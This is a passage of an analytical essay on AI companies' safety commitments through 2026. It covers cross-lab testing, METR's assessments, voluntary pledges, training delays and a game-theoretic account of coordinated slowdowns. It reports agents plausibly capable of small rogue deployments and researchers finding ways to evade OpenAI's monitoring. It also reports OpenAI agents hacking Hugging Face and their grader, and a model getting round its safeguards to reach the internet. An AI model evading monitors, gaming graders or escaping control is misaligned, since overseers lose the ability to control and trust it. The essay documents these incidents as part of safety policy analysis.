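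If the complete approach only needed more time, the two teams may have given it up too early, as the hospitals in Zollman's model can. The 18-month limit also implies a view about when powerful AI will arrive, because a team that expected it around 2050 would have less reason to hurry. People who want the same thing from interpretability can therefore disagree about methods because they disagree about the danger.

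### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They hoped to find problems that the developer's own tests had missed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. OpenAI supplied GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic supplied Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, so the results describe the models more than the products customers used.

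Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, and that the evaluations found flaws in both companies' models. The type of model seemed to matter as much as the company. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that both companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable.

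In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false claims but were often no help. OpenAI's models answered more often and were wrong more often. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The first model makes far fewer errors, but the second gives 60 correct answers instead of 25. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore accept the same results and each conclude that its own models are better.

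### METR's assessment of four companies

METR went further in early 2026 by studying AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them.

METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. It assessed their means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to stop it. METR expected making such a robust deployment to become considerably easier within months.

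This is relevant to the 2023 crux about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A concerned forecaster could point to the small deployments, and a sceptic could point to how easily people could shut them down. Evidence on a question that both sides chose can still fall between their predictions.

The pilot also showed that four competitors would accept the same outside assessor and roughly the same procedure. None had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could approve or remove confidential information about itself, and could have withdrawn before doing so without the public learning that it had taken part.

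METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That may have made it easier for the companies to take part, but it means readers can't tell from the report whether the four protect themselves equally well.

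Other tests have been more intrusive. METR lists exercises in which its researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. At OpenAI, two outside researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. This shared method has since led OpenAI to extend monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

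### The testing agreement that nearly happened

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to formalising their exchange in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that reporting, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's released models through an API, the connection software developers use. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

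The companies then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests some possible obstacles. Testing could expose trade secrets, and a competitor could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival could also become evidence in court if the company released the model anyway and it hurt someone.

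The reported terms weaken the case for secrecy as the explanation. The agreement covered only models that paying customers could already use, and the companies had tested each other's models the year before. Liability better explains the switch to a binding contract, but the 2025 exchange also produced written findings, which both companies published. The cause could equally have been something mundane, such as a dispute over wording or a change of priorities.

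Ehsan argues that testing would work only if every company had to do it, because a company that volunteers creates a record of its known risks, which it could avoid by refusing. This is plausible, but companies sometimes volunteer anyway, as they did in the 2025 exchange and METR's pilot. Mandatory testing could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford it.

The leading companies kept pursuing shared methods. In September 2026, as their leaders were calling for a slowdown, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been discussing a joint body to set industry standards. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was working with both rivals on safety.

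Control over audit results is still in dispute. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises a Reuters investigation from October 2026, says both companies sought control over what independent auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information. An auditor can protect secrets by removing a technical detail and stating that something is missing, as METR did when it judged a redaction important to its conclusions. But a company that can block the conclusion itself can agree to be tested and still prevent anyone else from learning that it failed.

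## Does the agreement hold when it is costly?

A company that believes in a safety measure and one that only claims to will behave alike until the measure requires a sacrifice. The best evidence about conduct therefore comes from times when companies had to spend money, give up secrets or risk letting a competitor get ahead.

In at least one clear case, AI companies have agreed in practice, acting on a similar worry in a similar way. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each been unable to rule out that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. All three added stronger safeguards, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. But these safeguards cost the companies much less than holding a model back, because they could keep selling the models.

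### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders look for faults in their models, develop ways of marking AI-made content, protect the weights of unreleased models, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

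*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

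A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned a mark, though it may still have protected its models. Companies have some reason not to publish security details, which can help thieves. But a competitor who can't tell whether a promise has been kept has little reason to match it. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

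The commitments also involved fairly little sacrifice. None required a company to stop training a model or give up a product, so even a perfect score would not show what a company would do if safety meant falling behind competitors.

### The pause that Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise, to pause training or deployment if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, though the company still publishes risk reports and plans for improving its safeguards.

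Anthropic said it made the change because tests had often failed to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to regulate, and one company might not be able to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights from hostile states. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic was still making that argument later in the year. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats a quotation in which the company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted.

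This argument is respectable, but accepting it removes most of what made the original promise informative. Any company can promise to stop if everyone else does, but a promise to stop alone would have shown outsiders how much Anthropic was prepared to lose. Anthropic withdrew that promise as the models were getting more dangerous. Still, written promises are an unreliable guide to what companies do. xAI broke its promise to publish test results, while Anthropic delayed a training run nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

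### The autumn of 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were already discussing a slowdown. Anthropic had urged AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An open letter then called for preparations to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most capable models.

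The discussion became more urgent when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the hack.

The main events of the following months combined statements, promises and actions:

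| Date | Said | Promised | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, warns that AI threatens humanity | Nothing | He resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree | Anthropic and OpenAI will give outside evaluators the access of employees | METR has worked inside Anthropic |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies endorse self-policing | Internal controls, outside auditors and board committees | Companies were already taking some of the steps |
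| 18 November | A public statement calls Anthropic unsafe | Nothing | Signatures only |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for a law, and OpenAI's leaders propose limits on superintelligence | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using some new models for capabilities research | Anthropic has delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work |

Coxon made a sacrifice by resigning, so his resignation is good evidence of what he believed, but it is no evidence of what his employer would do.

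A few days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He had changed his mind about a pause, which he thought made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

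Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three competing labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had already signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so his support is less of a break with his past than Berkowitz suggests. Amodei's change is better evidence of convergence, because he says he held a different view in 2023.

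They had agreed that AI development should be paced, but not on how fast it should go. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would "still seem fast". If one company thinks pacing means taking an extra month to test a model and another thinks it means an extra year, both can sincerely endorse his essay.

### Whether the evaluators have their access

The most specific promise in September came from Amodei, who said Anthropic was committing "now" to let outside evaluators work inside the company, check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

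Anthropic has at least partly kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had started giving this access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that the METR team had six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

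Some of this work had begun before the September promise, so the promise extended an existing arrangement and was easier to keep. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time staff, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR accepted no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

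The public got much less access than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. It could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on missing evidence. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't work out whether 1.3 or 3 is more likely.

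Сизов reports that under terms Anthropic described in October, the company could not veto publication and could remove only information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data or model designs. For the November assessment, however, METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Most of that work took place before the October announcement, which may explain the difference. A better test will be whether METR publishes its later reports under the narrower terms.

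When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to show them the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers go faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Withholding information that could help competitors is consistent with wanting a slower race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

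Even so, the access revealed something the public would not otherwise have known. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

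The difference matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside assessor publicly questioned the company's judgement on one of its own thresholds, which is more than most voluntary commitments have achieved.

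There is much less evidence that OpenAI has kept its matching promise. The three-week outside test of its monitoring was valuable, but Altman had endorsed continuing access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

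The accord gave some weight to outside checks, and its signatories included companies that had quarrelled over safety for years. But the accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said on the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth. Rugaber and colleagues point out that some companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The steps concern how a company checks its controls, and a company could carry out all of them without slowing down.

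There were plans for some oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump intended to create a ten-person board. The accord also left open turning its steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Two people can therefore welcome the same accord because one expects regulation to follow and the other hopes it won't be needed.

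Basu also notes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls are of little use if managers can ignore them, so an outside auditor would have to be able to discover and report it when they do.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited the pause commitment it had dropped in February. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatures.

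The signatories had little else in common. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Tegmark has spent years warning that AI might destroy humanity, while Pinker has long been sceptical of such predictions.

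This looks like another of Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements. A safety researcher might sign because Anthropic is building something too dangerous, and an accelerationist might sign because its warnings seem hypocritical or like an excuse for regulation. They would give Anthropic opposite advice. Most of them also risked very little by signing, since few people outside the company lose anything if its reputation suffers. So the range of names is good evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of agreement on what a safe company would do.

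### Two companies delay training

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

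Anthropic gave up more with these actions than with any others it took in this period. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would therefore use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

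But the delay affected only the next generation of models. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models and could keep improving them. Outsiders also can't easily tell how firm the November date was, since large projects often run late for ordinary reasons. METR's researchers might be able to check this, which is one practical use for evaluators inside a company.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this experimental. If a generation takes six months and each new model would otherwise be used immediately to develop its successor, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by nearly half, so the rule would become more restrictive in the situation that worries Amodei.

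OpenAI had already delayed some of its own training in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The two companies therefore acted similarly within about two months, though OpenAI was responding to a failure and Anthropic, by its own account, was taking a precaution.

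OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay mainly with another proposal. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for shared safety standards and for limits, revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit would be a serious restriction, but someone would first have to decide how to measure intelligence greater than our own.

### Why companies might call for a slowdown

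The simplest explanation is that the companies were responding to real dangers. The Hugging Face incident, METR's estimate of faster progress, and OpenAI's decision to delay training after a specific failure all support this. The evidence is less direct for Anthropic, because it had raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown before the essay and said that no incident caused its November delay.

Others suspect a commercial or political strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and about to sell shares to the public when its leader proposed a slowdown. A slowdown can benefit the company that is ahead. Berkowitz adds that the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, because elections were approaching and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to outlaw the most advanced AI.

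Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. The later delays partly answer him, because no law required them. Anthropic announced its delay after the election and after listing its shares, so it no longer needed the announcement to help sell them. The listing raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own listing because it had too much safety work to do, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

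Still, a reputation for caution can be worth money, as Amodei openly says. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and their rivals copy them to compete. If he is right, self-interest and safety are sometimes reasons for the same action, and we can't tell from the action which was the motive.

Karpf, a critic of the industry, and Amodei, the head of one of its leading companies, agree that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but they disagree about who should have the power to act on this. Karpf thinks the companies in the race should not police it, whatever their motives.

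### When it pays to slow down

A further explanation is that each company would prefer everyone to slow down but fears doing it alone. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow or race. In this invented example, higher numbers are better, and they include everything a company cares about, from profit to avoiding a disaster. The first number in each cell is for company A and the second is for company B:

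| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow, it should slow too, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to race, it should race, because 2 is better than 0. Both companies could get stuck racing even though each would be better off if both slowed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

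How much trust does A need? If p is the probability that B slows, A does better by slowing when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. Adding more companies makes this harder. Suppose A has five rivals, as each signatory of the White House accord does, and that slowing works only if all of them join in. If each rival is 90% likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only about 59% (0.9⁵). A would race even though it trusted every one of them fairly well.

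On this account, evaluators inside each company are valuable because they can tell competitors whether a promised slowdown is happening. Alaga and Schuett proposed a related scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Under their proposal, when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses, other developers learn of the result and pause related work, and they all resume only when they have adequate safeguards.

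But the numbers may be wrong. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dominate the market, A would do better by racing whatever B did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not solve it, because A would race even if an evaluator proved that B had slowed. The companies would also need a penalty for racing. In this example, a fine worth more than one point would make it better to slow when the other company slowed.

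The companies talk as if they are in a stag hunt, where trust would be enough for them to cooperate. This account also makes them look better than the alternative. Their conduct doesn't settle whether it is true. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without a binding promise from any other company, but a delay that short might let it keep most of its lead. Amodei wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which suggests he doesn't think trust is enough. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may also break antitrust law. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support, while Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

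### What governments have signed

Governments face a similar problem, and most of their joint statements have cost them little:

| Summit | Main subject of the declaration | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI, including catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
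| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits, mainly through voluntary projects | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the AI summit declaration at Bletchley, about 60 countries and organisations signed the one in Paris, and more than 80 countries signed the one in New Delhi. The increase doesn't by itself show convergence, because the subject changed. The Bletchley declaration was about the dangers of AI, while the later two gave more attention to access and economic development. None of the three required a government to restrict a model.

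The refusals to sign in Paris are informative because they drew criticism that signing would have avoided. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain objected that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't do enough about national security. So the two governments refused for partly different reasons. They may have rejoined the signatories in New Delhi only because the new text required less of them.

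During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it as a hotline. But a few days later, Trump said of cooperation with China, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading."

That remark describes the obstacle well. Amodei himself says democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so an American government that wants to keep that lead has a reason to refuse any limit China doesn't accept. He suggests starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then adding shared tests before release, and finally a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. The September channel falls short of even the ban, because agreeing to report accidents doesn't commit either government to preventing them.
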